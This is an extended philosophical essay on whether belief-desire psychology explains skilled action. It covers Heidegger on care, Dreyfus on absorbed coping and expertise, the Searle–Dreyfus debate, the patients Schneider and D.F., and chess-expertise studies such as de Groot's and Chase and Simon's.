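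Heidegger has an answer to this, because he is asking what makes a theoretical attitude possible, not in what order parts of the brain work. In section 69 he distinguishes his question from that of how science developed. He grants for the sake of argument that nothing would be ready-to-hand unless something were present-at-hand, just as there would be no steel hammers without steel. But he doubts it follows that being a hammer is founded on being a lump of steel.

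This answer protects the argument but limits its scope. If founding has nothing to do with what causes particular movements, section 13 supports only the priority claim and is compatible with the causal reading of the belief-desire model.

Heidegger also needs to explain how practical dealings with the things around us make beliefs about absent things possible. As Rouse points out, we can think about a basketball that isn't there, but we can't dribble one. When someone reaches for a light switch that isn't on the wall, her coping briefly fails and does not become coping with an imaginary switch. But a false belief about the switch is still a belief. If coping is always directed at actual surroundings, it is not obvious how it makes possible a state that can be wrong about things that do not exist. Heidegger asserts that delusion and error are modified forms of being-in-the-world, but he does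 not explain the modification in section 13.

### Why usefulness is not an added value

The belief-desire model divides the carpenter's relation to her hammer into beliefs about the facts and desires that explain why those facts matter to her. In section 21 Heidegger attacks a similar division in philosophers who follow Descartes. They start with extended matter, add qualities such as hardness, and then add values such as "useful" or "beautiful", hoping to arrive at the things people live with.

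Heidegger objects that a value added in this way is just one more property of a present-at-hand object, so adding it doesn't explain what it is to be useful. He also argues that nobody would know which values to add without first looking at the hammer as people use it, so those who try to rebuild the useful thing out of bare facts have no plan to follow. Hubert Dreyfus later used this argument against the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky.

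The objection about building without a plan is weaker than Heidegger wants it to be. Chemists had to be acquainted with water before they could explain it as a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, but that doesn't make their explanation any worse. The objection to treating values as extra properties is better, but it applies mainly to people who think of value as something added to the object. A belief-desire theorist can say that usefulness is a relation between an object's properties and people's desires. A hammer is useful because its head is hard and heavy enough to drive nails and people want to drive nails.

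That explains why a hammer is more useful than a sponge, but it leaves out the difference between a tool and anything that happens to work. A stone can drive nails without being a hammer, and a hammer is still *for* hammering when its handle has snapped. To explain this difference, the theorist has to bring in the people who make hammers, the customs of carpentry and the other tools used with hammers. She will probably describe these in terms of further beliefs and desires. Heidegger's argument does not rule this out in advance, but it does show how much she has to include.

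### What desire depends on

In section 41 Heidegger argues that willing, wishing and urge presuppose care (*Sorge*), his name for the structure of Dasein's being as a whole. Care in this sense is not worry or affection, and carefree people have it too. It has three aspects. Dasein is ahead of itself, because it is always living towards some way it could be. It is already in a world that it did not choose. And it is absorbed in the things it is dealing with. A student nurse, for example, is living towards being a nurse, in a society that already has hospitals, while busy with a bandage.

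1. To will something is to take hold of it as a thing to deal with or to bring about.
2. This requires that there already be something for the sake of which the person acts, a world in which there are things to deal with, and a way she could be that involves the thing she wills.
3. These requirements belong to the structure of care.
4. Wishing and urge modify the same structure. Someone who merely wishes hankers after possibilities without taking them up, and an urge crowds out all possibilities but one.
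5. So willing, wishing and urge presuppose care, and nobody can construct care out of them.

The first half of the conclusion is plausible for most of what people want. The nurse could not want to pass her practical exam if nursing did not exist, or if it did not matter to her how her life went. The second half does not follow. A move in chess presupposes a game of chess, yet the game consists of moves. Care might likewise be just the organised whole of a person's beliefs and desires. Heidegger would say that there are no separate desires to organise, because every desire already has the structure of care. But every chess move also has its place in the game. He needs a further reason to think that the for-the-sake-of-which is not itself a desire.

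The argument also applies only to Dasein. Heidegger says that urge and addiction depend on care when they occur in Dasein, but he allows that they may be basic to creatures that merely live. A hungry cat that goes to its bowl therefore falls outside the argument. If the cat wants food without having care, then care is a condition of how people want things, not of desire as such. A defender of the belief-desire model who thinks that cats have simple beliefs and desires can accept everything in section 41.

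Care also seems to be present whatever a person does. Heidegger says that someone who is resting, enjoying herself or just looking at something has care as much as someone engaged in politics. The notion therefore risks being as empty as critics find Davidson's pro-attitudes. In section 42 Heidegger replies that structures such as care only look empty and have a definite content of their own. He is partly right, because care has distinct aspects that we can look for in each case. But it is hard to say what a person would have to do to show that she lacked care.

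### Could the background be more beliefs and desires?

A defender of the model can reply to all of these arguments by granting that nobody has a belief or a desire in isolation, but saying that the background consists of more beliefs and desires. On this view, the carpenter believes that hammers drive nails, that nails hold boards together and that roofs keep out the rain, and she wants to be a good carpenter. These would be standing attitudes, so she need not think about them as she works.

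In section 31 Heidegger connects understanding with competence. In German as in English, to understand something can mean to be able to manage it. Someone who has never held a hammer does not learn to use one by acquiring more true beliefs about hammers. A defender of the belief-desire model can accept this and count the ability as an extra ingredient, as Smith did with instrumental rationality, but she then admits that part of the background is neither belief nor desire.

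Heidegger's account of deliberation suggests a regress. Before the carpenter can think "if the joint is to hold, then I'll need longer nails", she must already have a grasp of the whole job. If that grasp consisted of more conclusions reached by deliberating, she would have needed another grasp of the job to reach them, and so on. At some point she must understand her situation without having deliberated about it. This is a good argument against the view that all understanding depends on prior deliberation. But it leaves open whether the understanding she starts with consists of beliefs, because a belief can guide someone who never deliberates about it.

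The remaining question is whether the for-the-sake-of-which could be a desire. Heidegger says in section 31 that projecting oneself into a possibility has nothing to do with following a thought-out plan. People do not hold their possibilities before their minds, and doing so would turn them into facts to be inspected. For a carpenter, being a carpenter settles which actions are worth considering, but it is not itself one of the things she considers. Rouse adds that coping has no conditions of success that anyone could state beforehand. A cyclist on changing ground succeeds by adjusting to it as she goes, and people maintain their place in a practice in much the same way.

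But a desire can be open-ended. Someone may want an interesting life and not know what would satisfy her until she has lived much of it. If that counts as a desire, so does the wish to be a good carpenter, and at least on the interpretive reading, the carpenter clearly has this desire. The disagreement with Heidegger is then largely about whether "desire" is a helpful word for something so general.

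On the architectural reading, the disagreement is real. A defender of the belief-desire model has to say which stored items make up someone's familiarity with a workshop, and how each one is ready when she needs it. Heidegger's claim that we grasp the whole before its parts makes this look unpromising, but the claim is about how workshops appear to people who work in them, and it doesn't settle how their brains achieve this grasp.

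### Did Heidegger hold the view that Dreyfus gives him?

*Being-in-the-World* (1991) is Hubert Dreyfus's commentary on the first half of Heidegger's book. According to Dreyfus, Heidegger does not deny that people sometimes relate to objects through beliefs and desires, but he considers this derivative and intermittent. White quotes another line from the commentary, in which Dreyfus places "'mindless' everyday coping skills" at the foundation of Heidegger's approach, as the basis of all intelligibility. Steven Crowell adopted the word "mindless" to describe this coping.

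"Derivative" fits the text well, since Heidegger says more or less the same about knowing in section 13, but "mindless" fits badly because his carpenter has circumspection and deliberates in the middle of her work. In section 32 he says that seeing something as a table or a door already involves understanding and interpreting it, even if one asserts nothing about it. As White reports, Sacha Golob thinks that Dreyfus relies on too intellectual and detached a notion of concepts and representations. Hammering involves no concepts if using a concept means contemplating something, but if it only means taking a thing as a hammer, Heidegger's carpenter may be using concepts throughout her work.

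It is also doubtful that Heidegger divided human understanding into practical know-how and theoretical knowledge. In section 31 he describes a single kind of understanding, from which thinking and intuition are both remotely derived, and in section 41 he denies that care gives the practical attitude priority over the theoretical. He calls our dealings with things "concern", but says this is not because people are mostly practical. Dreyfus can fairly point out that section 15 puts use before observation in everyday life, and that Heidegger thinks we have to get past the ready-to-hand to reach what is merely present-at-hand. But that is an order among the things we encounter, and it does not require separate faculties for practical and theoretical understanding.

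Some readers keep part of Dreyfus's view. Rouse sets out his account of coping without assuming that coping is tacit or free of theory, and treats these as further claims open to debate. Bergamin (2016), in *In the Beginning was the Word*, observes that Heidegger at first looks closer to Dreyfus's opponent John McDowell, who holds that reason is involved in everything people do. Heidegger, too, denies that a human being is an animal with reason added. Bergamin nevertheless defends a partly Dreyfusian reading, on which our everyday dealings resemble the way animals get about, while what is essentially human remains tied to language. He says he wants to adapt Heidegger's ideas more than to interpret them.

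Heidegger's text clearly supports the priority claim, at least for human beings, but gives much less support to the claim that beliefs and desires do not produce skilled action. In section 41 he concedes that, within certain limits, one can always describe willing and wishing appropriately without understanding care. A philosopher who says the carpenter went to the shop because she wanted nails could say the same. Dreyfus needed other support for the stronger claim, and he drew much of it from Merleau-Ponty's account of the body.

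## Whether skilled action needs a goal represented in the agent

Merleau-Ponty thought that a skilled person and a beginner looking at the same thing see different situations. Hubert Dreyfus used this idea to explain how someone could act well without representing either her goal or the features of the situation that bear on it. He combined Merleau-Ponty's notions of the intentional arc and maximal grip. The intentional arc is the way past experience changes how things look and what they call for. Maximal grip is the body's tendency to move to get a better hold on whatever it is dealing with.

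### How experience changes the look of things

A driver who once skidded on a shiny patch of road now slows down for such patches. A natural explanation is that she has stored a memory of the skid, the new patch reminds her of it because the two are similar, and she adds what she remembers to what she sees. Husserl gave roughly this explanation of why we see a house from the front as having a back. Merleau-Ponty objected that any two experiences are similar in countless ways. The patch resembles the road where she skidded, but it also resembles a polished table and a wet roof. To be reminded of the right thing, she must already see the patch as a treacherous bit of road, which is what the memory was supposed to explain.

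Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, concludes that what a driver has learned changes how the road looks to her, for example by making it look slippery, and isn't something she adds to what she sees. As she gains experience, bends that used to look alike begin to look different, and she responds to each in its own way. If a response turns out badly, or it isn't clear how to respond to a bend, she learns to make finer distinctions. This loop between the driver and the road is the intentional arc, which Dreyfus thought developed over the five stages from novice to expert.

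What a situation calls for also depends on the perceiver's body and upbringing. In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, Dreyfus gives the example of a chair, which can look like something to sit on only to a creature that gets tired and has knees that bend the right way. The creature must also have learned to sit and grown up among people who sit on chairs. In traditional Japan, he says, a chair would not have drawn anyone to sit down.

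Merleau-Ponty's objection works well against the idea that people compare what they see with memories they can inspect. It is weaker against an unconscious mechanism, because a brain could be built to respond to some similarities and ignore others without first recognising anything. Dreyfus himself says that the structure of the brain, the order in which people encounter things and what satisfies them all restrict which situations they treat as alike. A theorist who appeals to stored memories can say that the same restrictions determine which memory the brain retrieves.

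### Moving towards an optimum

People looking at a painting in a gallery step back or forward until they can take in both the whole and the details. Few of them have a distance in mind. Merleau-Ponty held that every object has a best distance and angle from which to see it, and that we tend towards these without thinking. Dreyfus extended the idea to skilled action in general, holding that when someone's relation to her surroundings departs from the optimum, she feels a tension and moves in a way that relieves it.

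His favourite example is a tennis stroke. A beginner tries to keep her eye on the ball and her racket perpendicular to the court. An expert who is playing well feels her arm go up and the racket move into position, as if to complete a pattern made up of the court, the ball and her running opponent. She cannot say what angle the racket should be at, and she senses only whether she is moving towards or away from the right position.

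Dreyfus compared skilled coping to flying with a radio beacon that sounds a warning when the aircraft drifts off course and is silent while it is on course. The beacon guides the pilot even when silent, because it would sound if he drifted. Similarly, a tennis player whose stroke is going well may feel nothing in particular while the situation on court continues to guide her. The comparison shows how an action can be under control without the agent attending to it. But somebody chose the aircraft's course and set up the beacon to mark it, so Dreyfus still had to explain how a person could approach an optimum that nobody has in mind.

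Dreyfus used Merleau-Ponty's analogy of a soap bubble to explain how skilled action can reach an optimum that the agent doesn't represent. Each bit of the film responds only to the forces next to it, yet the bubble becomes a sphere without representing one. Dreyfus saw that the children's game of "hot" and "cold" seems to count against him, since the player who calls out the clues has to know where the object is hidden. He answered that a system can register which direction would be an improvement without registering where the best point is, and he borrowed the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how the brain might do this. He also suggested that the optimum comes from past experience. An expert who responds to each situation in a way that worked before will achieve her old objectives without still having them as goals, so her coping can be "purposive without the agent entertaining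 a purpose".

Dreyfus is right that moving towards an end point does not require a representation of it. A walker in fog who keeps going downhill may reach a stream without knowing that it is there. But the tension a player feels can be wrong. She may feel badly placed when she is well placed, or feel comfortable when she is about to miss. If a representation is an inner state that can be correct or incorrect about something, her feeling of being badly placed seems to be one. Dreyfus has shown how she could play without representing the finished stroke, but not that she represents nothing.

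The idea of relieving tension also oversimplifies, as Dreyfus concedes in a note to *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, an undated version of his argument. Some absorbed coping, such as carrying on a conversation, does not seem to work this way. He says the idea best fits the basic skills people use to get around.

### Two patients

Merleau-Ponty used the term "motor intentionality" for the body's own way of being directed at things. If it is separate from thinking about things, brain damage might destroy one and spare the other. Philosophers have cited two patients in whom this seems to have happened.

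Schneider was a German soldier who suffered a head wound in the First World War. The psychologist Adhémar Gelb and the neurologist Kurt Goldstein studied him for years, and Merleau-Ponty relied on their reports. Schneider could grasp his nose when asked, but he could not point to it. He could quickly move his hand to where a mosquito was biting him, but he could not point to a place on his skin that the doctor touched. Merleau-Ponty asked how someone could know where his nose is when he has to hold it but not when he has to point to it. Dreyfus answered, as Webber (2002) reports in *Doing without representation*, that no representation governed the grasping. If Schneider had represented the location of his nose, he could have used that representation to point.

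The case is open to serious doubt. The neurologist Georg Goldenberg argued in 2003 that Schneider may have learned, over many examinations, to produce the symptoms his doctors' theory predicted. Other researchers still think he had a genuine visual disorder. Even if the original reports are accurate, Schneider had so many difficulties with seeing, thinking and moving that it is hard to show that the loss of any one capacity caused his failure to point.

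The second patient, known as D.F., has been studied much more rigorously. Carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988 left her unable to recognise objects by their shape. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues showed her a slot that they could set at different angles. She did very badly when asked to hold up a card and turn it to match the slot, but when asked to post the card through the slot, she turned it to the correct angle while her hand was still on its way. She also could not show the widths of different blocks with her finger and thumb, but when she reached out to pick one up, her grip opened by the right amount before she touched it. Milner and Goodale concluded that the brain uses one visual pathway to recognise things and another to guide action.

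Later experiments complicated this result. In 2012 Thomas Schenk used a mirror to show D.F. an object at a place where her hand would find either an object or nothing. When her hand found nothing, her grip no longer matched the width of what she saw, which suggested that she had been using touch to compensate for poor vision. Milner, Goodale and their colleagues replied that closing one's fingers on empty air is only pretending to grasp. In a further test, her hand always met an object of the same width while the width she saw varied. Touch therefore gave her no information about the width she saw, yet her grip still followed it. Other researchers have found that some of her visually guided movements are abnormal and that her brain damage is not confined to one pathway. The strict division of labour between the two pathways is therefore in doubt, but D.F. can evidently guide some actions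 with visual information that she cannot use to answer questions.

Sean Kelly, a philosopher sympathetic to Dreyfus, took D.F. as evidence for motor intentionality, because she seems to grasp the angle of the slot only in the act of posting. But the scientists who studied her describe the second pathway as computing size and orientation, which sounds like representation. John Searle, Dreyfus's main opponent on this question, cites the same research by Milner and Goodale in *The Phenomenological Illusion* (2005) to support the view that much of our intentionality (the directedness of mental states at things), even in vision, is unconscious. D.F. also knew that she was supposed to post the card, so her case doesn't count against her having a goal, even though it counts against the idea that a belief about the slot's angle guided her hand.

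### Searle's intention in action

Searle and Dreyfus were colleagues at Berkeley who argued in print for years. In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle analysed mental states by their conditions of satisfaction, which are what must be the case for a belief to be true, a desire to be fulfilled or an intention to be carried out. He distinguished a prior intention, formed before acting, from an intention in action, which the agent has while acting. According to Searle, every action involves an intention in action, even when there is no prior intention, as when a man jumps up and paces about during an argument.

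An intention in action is satisfied only if it causes the bodily movement. Suppose our driver is about to lift her foot from the accelerator when a cramp jerks it away. Her foot has gone where she wanted, but she has not carried out her intention, because the intention did not cause the movement. Searle supports this with the case of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's patients, whose limbs moved when he stimulated their motor cortex. The patients denied that they had moved their limbs. Searle holds that the intention in action distinguishes a movement a person performs from the same movement produced by stimulation.

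Searle did not think that an intention could work by itself. Someone told to cut the grass and someone told to cut the cake do different things, and the word "cut" does not tell them which. Further instructions would help only if people already knew how to take them. To end this regress, Searle posited the Background, a set of abilities and habits that are not representations but allow representations to work. A person who decides to walk to the door relies on her ability to balance and on the solidity of the floor without having beliefs about either. A beginning skier thinks about where to put her weight. Searle thought that practice gives an expert's body the ability to ski without that instruction, rather than leading her to follow it unconsciously.

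This is close to what Dreyfus says about expertise, and he and Searle disagreed about less than their exchanges suggest. Kelly (2005), in *Closing the Gap*, points out that both are realists about the universe, and expects phenomenology and logical analysis to conflict over conditions of satisfaction instead. *Dreyfus Searle Debate* (2019) asks whether people can state in propositions what they know in practical coping. It defends a position nearer to Dreyfus's, but doubts that a careful description of experience supports Dreyfus's claim that the background is the foundation of the foreground.

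Searle and Dreyfus still disagree about the action itself. Searle thinks that an expert skier's intention to ski down the course extends to every shift of her weight, so she makes each shift intentionally even though she does not represent it separately. Dreyfus thinks that an intention may get her onto the slope but that she doesn't need one to keep skiing well.

### The argument over the tennis stroke

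Dreyfus accepts Searle's requirement that an action must be able to succeed or fail, and even says that our actions must aim to bring the world into line with what we would want if we thought about it. But he rejects Searle's further requirement that the agent must have the conditions of success in mind as a goal, or at least be able to entertain them consciously, because the tennis player cannot say what position she is moving towards. He replaces this requirement with conditions of improvement. The player can tell that her stroke is getting better or worse without any prior idea of a perfect one.

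Dreyfus also has to distinguish the person absorbed in a skilled action from Penfield's patients, because she too feels that something is drawing the movement out of her. He answers that she lets the situation move her, whereas the electrode forces the patient to move. On his view, a movement in absorbed coping is an action if the person could stop it at will and if it comes from the pattern that she and her situation form together. These conditions seem too weak. Someone who catches a yawn from someone else could stifle it, and the sight of the other person seems to draw it out of him, but he doesn't usually yawn on purpose. Dreyfus can say that a yawn is not an appropriate response to the situation, but he would then have to explain what makes a response appropriate without mentioning anything the person is trying to do.

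Searle replies that the notion of conditions of improvement contradicts itself if Dreyfus uses it to avoid representation.

1. A condition is always a condition that something is the case, so it is already propositional.
2. A representation, as Searle uses the word, is anything that sets conditions of this kind. It need not be a sentence or a picture in the head.
3. All intentionality involves a subject dealing with an object, whether or not it feels that way.
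4. The player can succeed or fail in improving her stroke, so conditions of improvement are one variety of conditions of satisfaction.

According to Searle, Dreyfus misses this because he assumes that whatever does not show up in experience is not there, an error Searle calls "the phenomenological illusion". Getting up and walking to the door feels different when we concentrate on it than when we do it without thinking, but Searle says that the action succeeds under the same conditions either way. A good player may feel as if her racket were part of her arm, although it contains no nerves.

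Searle is right that the feeling of an action does not settle its structure, but his reply is less damaging than it looks because he uses "representation" so broadly. Dreyfus had already agreed that a stroke can succeed or fail, and on Searle's definition that is nearly all it takes for the stroke to involve a representation. The proposition that the stroke should get better also does not specify which way to turn the racket. If the player knows that only through her skill, then the Background guides the stroke, much as Dreyfus thought. White reports a relevant distinction of Rouse's: some philosophers use "conceptual content" for something that actually operates in a performance, and others use it for a performance that we can properly assess by rational standards. Dreyfus's arguments could threaten the first idea but not the second, and Searle's talk of conditions of satisfaction often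 amounts to the second.

Searle goes beyond this when he claims that the intention in action *causes* the movement. He argues by asking what we would say, or what would be the case, if things were different. This is a good way to find out when we would count a stroke as successful. It can also show that a movement carries out the player's intention only if the intention causes it, but it can't show that any state with that content moves her arm during a rally.

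### Beliefs and desires as dispositions

A defender of the belief-desire model can avoid the question of what happens in the player's mind during the stroke by treating beliefs and desires as dispositions, as Smith did. On this view, her desire to win the point and her belief that a shot down the line will win it consist in what she would do in various circumstances. She would hit the ball across the court if her opponent moved to cover the line, and let it go if her opponent fell and hurt herself. These things can be true of her while she is aware only of the ball, just as a glass on a shelf is fragile even though nothing is happening to it.

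Dreyfus has trouble rejecting this dispositional account, since he grants that the player can stop at will and that her stroke serves what she would want if she thought about it. He can reply, without mentioning a desire, that when her opponent falls, the whole situation changes and no longer calls for a stroke. But then he and the dispositional theorist predict the same behaviour and differ over how to describe it. The dispositional defence therefore works very well for the interpretive reading of the model. It works less well for the causal reading, because it is unclear how much we explain by saying that she hit the ball because she was disposed to hit it.

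The defence risks the emptiness that critics found in pro-attitudes, because we can make any stroke fit the model by choosing new beliefs and desires for the player after each one. To test the model, we have to learn what she believes and wants from something other than her strokes, such as what she says or how she bets, and then see whether her strokes change when her beliefs and desires do. The simulator in which the driver tries to spin the car would provide such a test, but only if her foot kept lifting when she had time to stop it. A single lift would show little, because people who act on their beliefs and desires also make slips.

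Dreyfus's idea that experts achieve their old objectives without having them as goals suggests that failures like this should sometimes occur. But he also says that an expert who meets something new is startled and has to go back to deliberating, so his view is also compatible with the driver managing to spin the car. His view is as hard to refute as the dispositional defence unless he says in advance which changes will leave the expert coping as before.

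Another test is whether a person can use the information that guides a movement for other purposes. Someone who believes that a slot is upright can normally say so, or turn a card to match it. D.F. could do neither reliably, yet she posted the card correctly. It is better to accept that no belief about the slot guided her hand, and that the belief-desire model fails for this part of what she did. Crediting her with a belief that works only when she is posting things would just restate that she can post them.

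In other cases the model gives no answer, rather than a wrong one. Dreyfus describes a study in which Air Force psychologists recorded the eye movements of instructor pilots in simulated flight. The instructors taught beginners a rule for the order in which to look at the instruments, and thought they followed it themselves. Their eyes did not follow it, or any other rule the psychologists could find. It still makes sense to say that the instructors looked at the panel because they wanted to fly safely and believed the instruments would help them. But nobody could have predicted the order of their glances from this desire and belief, and the belief they would have cited to explain the order was false. On a dispositional account, the instructors did have the desire to fly safely and the belief that the instruments would help, but these did not determine where they looked next.

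### Coping without deliberation and coping without representation

Even if no belief or desire governs the details of a skilled movement, something else in the agent may represent those details. Webber argues that Dreyfus overlooks this possibility. Webber defines a concept by its role in inference. On this definition, having the concept of a cat means having connected beliefs about cats, such as that they are tame and smaller than houses. A conceptual representation is made up of concepts, so it is connected to others by inference. A nonconceptual representation also specifies how things are or should be, but the person cannot infer beliefs from it or put it into words.

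Webber uses this distinction to answer Dreyfus's three main arguments. Dreyfus points out that a stroke can feel right even if a gust of wind carries the ball out, and can feel clumsy even if the ball lands in. He adds that a stroke can feel more or less right, while the ball either goes over the net or doesn't. Webber replies that the player may represent both the movement and the result, so she can achieve one without the other. She may also represent an ideal movement, which her actual stroke matches more or less closely.

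Dreyfus's second argument is that the player cannot represent how to turn her racket because she does not know what she does with it. Webber thinks this shows only that she has no conceptual representation of the movement. Similarly, he argues that Schneider could have had a nonconceptual representation of grasping his nose, which would not have helped him point to it because he could not draw inferences from that representation.

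People in a lift shuffle about until they are a comfortable distance apart. The distance depends on their culture, and none of them could state it. Dreyfus thinks they simply respond to a sense of being too close. Webber says their nervous systems may specify the right distance even though the people don't know what it is.

These replies show that people can cope without deliberating or being able to say what they are doing, and still represent a goal. Dreyfus's arguments do not exclude this. By the end of the 2002 paper he says that the brain state he has in mind could be called a representation "only in the very weak sense" that it incorporates past experience and leads to action. *Refocusing the question* (Dreyfus 2002), his reply to commentators that year, distinguishes propositional representations from brain representations in its full title. His case against propositional representations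 in fluent coping is fairly strong, but his case against brain representations depends on whether his preferred model of the brain is correct, because attending to how tennis feels could not reveal such states.

Webber claims only that Dreyfus has failed to rule out nonconceptual representations, not that they are there. If reliably ending up in a certain state were enough for representation, the soap film would represent a sphere. To say that the lift passengers represent a distance, we would want evidence of some state in them that could be set wrongly and would then make them stand too close or too far apart without feeling uncomfortable. Experiments that shift people's sense of where things are, for example with prisms, give this kind of evidence for reaching. After people adapt to the prisms and take them off, they miss in the opposite direction for a while, which makes it natural to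 say that something in them temporarily misrepresents where the target is.

Webber's proposal does not restore the belief-desire model for the details of a movement either. The states it describes are not beliefs, because the player can neither infer them from her beliefs nor infer beliefs from them, and a nonconceptual goal is not much like the desires in Davidson's examples. If such states exist, they carry out what she wants without being part of her reasons, but her reasons must still affect them somehow. When she decides to lob the ball because her opponent has come up to the net, the decision changes how her arm moves, although by Webber's definition she cannot have inferred the new movement from the decision. Searle has a similar difficulty, since he does not explain in detail how an intention draws on abilities that represent nothing. Dreyfus can avoid it while the player is absorbed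 in the rally, but he allows that people stop and deliberate when coping fails, and then he too has to explain how a thought can change a skilled movement.

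## Whether experts act without thinking

The question of how a thought can change a skilled movement is pressing only if skilled people think while they act. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus held that they mostly don't. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, they wrote that an expert normally does not calculate, solve problems or even think, but "just does what normally works". They based this on their description of how an adult learns a skill from an instructor, which appeared in an early version in their book *Mind over Machine* (1986). The description has five stages, and they illustrate each with a driver and a chess player.

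### From novice to expert

An instructor starts a *novice* driver on features she can recognise without experience, such as the speedometer reading, and gives her rules for acting on them, such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour. A novice chess player learns a numerical value for each piece and a rule to exchange pieces whenever she will capture more value than she loses. Neither has much to decide once she has worked out which rule applies. Both do badly, because the car stalls if the driver changes up too early on a hill, and an opponent can offer the chess player a valuable piece as bait.

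An *advanced beginner* has seen enough examples to notice things that nobody can define exactly. The driver changes gear when she hears the engine racing or straining, instead of relying only on the speedometer. The chess player recognises a weakened king's side and knows the maxim to attack it. Both are still following instructions, but ones that require a little experience to follow.

A learner becomes *competent* by choosing a plan, which lets her ignore most of what she can now notice. A competent driver on a slip road no longer thinks about her gears, but she has to decide whether she is going too fast. A competent chess player, roughly a strong club player, decides to attack the enemy king. She can then disregard any losses and weaknesses that don't affect the attack, but she has no rule for judging whether the plan is good or when to begin. Stuart Dreyfus thinks responsibility for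 these choices makes her care about the result in a new way, and that she will not improve further unless she does. He cites Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, in which those who avoided emotional involvement stopped improving.

A *proficient* driver feels in her seat that she is going too fast, but she still has to decide whether to brake or only ease off. A chess master likewise sees at once that she should attack but has to calculate how. According to Stuart Dreyfus, reacting takes longer to learn than seeing because there are far more ways to react to a situation than to see it.

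The *expert* doesn't have to decide on the reaction either, because she has learned to tell apart situations that call for different reactions. The driver's foot lifts, and the grandmaster sees the best move. Stuart Dreyfus estimates that an expert chess player can distinguish roughly 100,000 types of position. Hubert Dreyfus estimates 50,000 and supposes that drivers can distinguish a similar number of situations on the road.

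Stuart had captained the Harvard chess team and believed that his analytic approach had held him back. The chess example also makes the model easier to test than most descriptions of experience, since it implies that grandmasters, unlike masters, usually don't need to calculate their moves.

### Not needing to deliberate and being harmed by it

An expert might not need to deliberate but still perform just as well when she does. Prospect's obituary *Hubert L Dreyfus 1927-2017* attributes a stronger claim to him, that using rules or deliberating will interfere with an expert's dribbling of a basketball. Dreyfus and Dreyfus give a reason to expect this. They think that an expert who starts to examine her rules for choosing goals, or her reasons for choosing actions, will drop back to the competent stage.

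White reports Dreyfus's view that highly deliberative action is a sign that someone lacks expertise. That could be true even if deliberation were harmless, just as people studying a map are more likely than others to be lost even though the map didn't cause it.

Testing whether experts need deliberation requires taking it away, for example by giving them less time or something else to think about, while testing whether it harms them requires getting them to deliberate more. Much of the argument over the Dreyfuses' view has gone wrong because people have used results from one kind of test to support claims that need the other.

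### Playing chess while adding numbers

Stuart Dreyfus tried to keep Julio Kaplan, an international master, from deliberating while he played chess. Kaplan had to add numbers as fast as he could, hearing about one a second, while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master-level player. He more than held his own over a series of games, and Stuart and his brother Hubert concluded that he could play fluently without time to look for problems or construct plans.

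The demonstration is hard to evaluate. Neither Stuart Dreyfus's paper nor the brothers' essay gives the number of games, the score or the accuracy of Kaplan's sums. Neither compares the results with games in which he didn't have to add. If he would normally have won nine games out of ten against this opponent and won six while adding, he would have more than held his own, but the adding would have made him play much worse.

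Kaplan's opponent was a master, who on the Dreyfuses' scale is only proficient and so has to calculate how to carry out a plan. Five seconds leaves little time for that, so the time limit may have hurt the opponent more than Kaplan. If it did, the result reflects the opponent's handicap as well as Kaplan's intuition.

Trevor Robbins and colleagues ran experiments in 1996 with some of the controls that the demonstration lacked. They asked chess players of widely different strength to find the best move in tactical positions while doing a second task. A task that occupied the players' inner speech had little effect. Working a keypad made their choices worse, and producing random letters, which demands constant attention, made them much worse. The decline was about the same for strong and weak players, although the Dreyfuses' model suggests it should have been smaller for the strong ones.

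The players in the 1996 experiments were solving problems, not playing at five seconds a move, and many of them would not count as experts on the Dreyfuses' scale. The experiments therefore don't show that Kaplan was deliberating, but they make it risky to assume that adding numbers occupied everything he would have used to deliberate. Addition relies heavily on inner speech, which the players in the experiments hardly needed. Kaplan's case shows that one very good player can produce strong moves while much of his attention is elsewhere. This refutes the view that every good move requires a careful comparison of alternatives, but it doesn't show how much such comparison would have helped him.

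### What strong players see and what they consider

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a strong chess player, had already studied how grandmasters choose moves when they have time to think. He showed players an unfamiliar position and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. The English edition of his book, *Thought and choice in chess* (de Groot, 1978), includes the transcripts and identifies the grandmasters and masters, who were anonymous in the Dutch original.

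Adriaan de Groot compared how five grandmasters and five strong amateurs analyzed one chess position. The grandmasters considered about 35 moves in all and the amateurs about 31, and both groups looked at most about seven half-moves ahead, but the grandmasters chose better moves. If they didn't search much more, they presumably saw better where to search, which supports the Dreyfuses' emphasis on how a situation looks to an expert. Neil Charness later found that stronger players do look somewhat further ahead, but nobody has shown that deeper search accounts for the whole difference.

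The same transcripts count against the claim that an expert does not calculate. The grandmasters typically thought for several minutes, often returning to the same move and following it further each time. Asking them to think aloud may have encouraged this, and the Dreyfuses make an exception for experts in unfamiliar situations. But that exception has to cover much of serious chess, because most games reach a position after the opening that neither player has seen before.

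De Groot also showed players a position for between two and ten seconds and asked them to set it up again from memory. Grandmasters and masters placed about 93 per cent of some 25 pieces correctly, and weaker players did much worse. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner, and added boards with the pieces placed at random. The master's large advantage disappeared on the random boards, so he didn't just have a better memory.

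Chase and Simon inferred from the pauses between one piece and the next that players remember a position in chunks, which are familiar groups of a few pieces. Simon estimated that a master knows about 50,000 of them. The Dreyfuses use the figure but reject the explanation. Hubert Dreyfus says that an expert doesn't need to remember any positions, because each type of position calls for its own response. Stuart discusses a brain-imaging study from 2001 that found different patterns of activity in grandmasters and amateurs. The researchers took this to mean that grandmasters were retrieving chunks from memory, and Stuart rightly objects that the data don't show this. The data also don't show that the grandmasters were playing without stored chunks.

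Chess skill also involves more than recognising chunks. In 1982 Dennis Holding and Robert Reynolds briefly showed players positions that made no chess sense. Stronger players remembered these no better than weaker ones, but they still found better moves when they had time to think. The Dreyfuses could reply that the players had to deliberate because the positions were unfamiliar. But then deliberating well is part of what makes these players good at chess, and the five-stage model does little to explain how they got better at deliberating.

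### Fast chess and slow chess

The Dreyfuses say that excellent players can move every five to ten seconds, or even faster, "without any serious degradation in performance". Bruce Burns's 2004 study of blitz tournaments seems to support them. Each player in a blitz game has five minutes for all her moves, less than 5 per cent of the time in an ordinary tournament game. In three sets of tournaments, Burns found that players' blitz results closely matched their general strength, accounting for up to 81 per cent of the variance in their ratings. Much of what separates stronger players from weaker ones must therefore be available to them within seconds.

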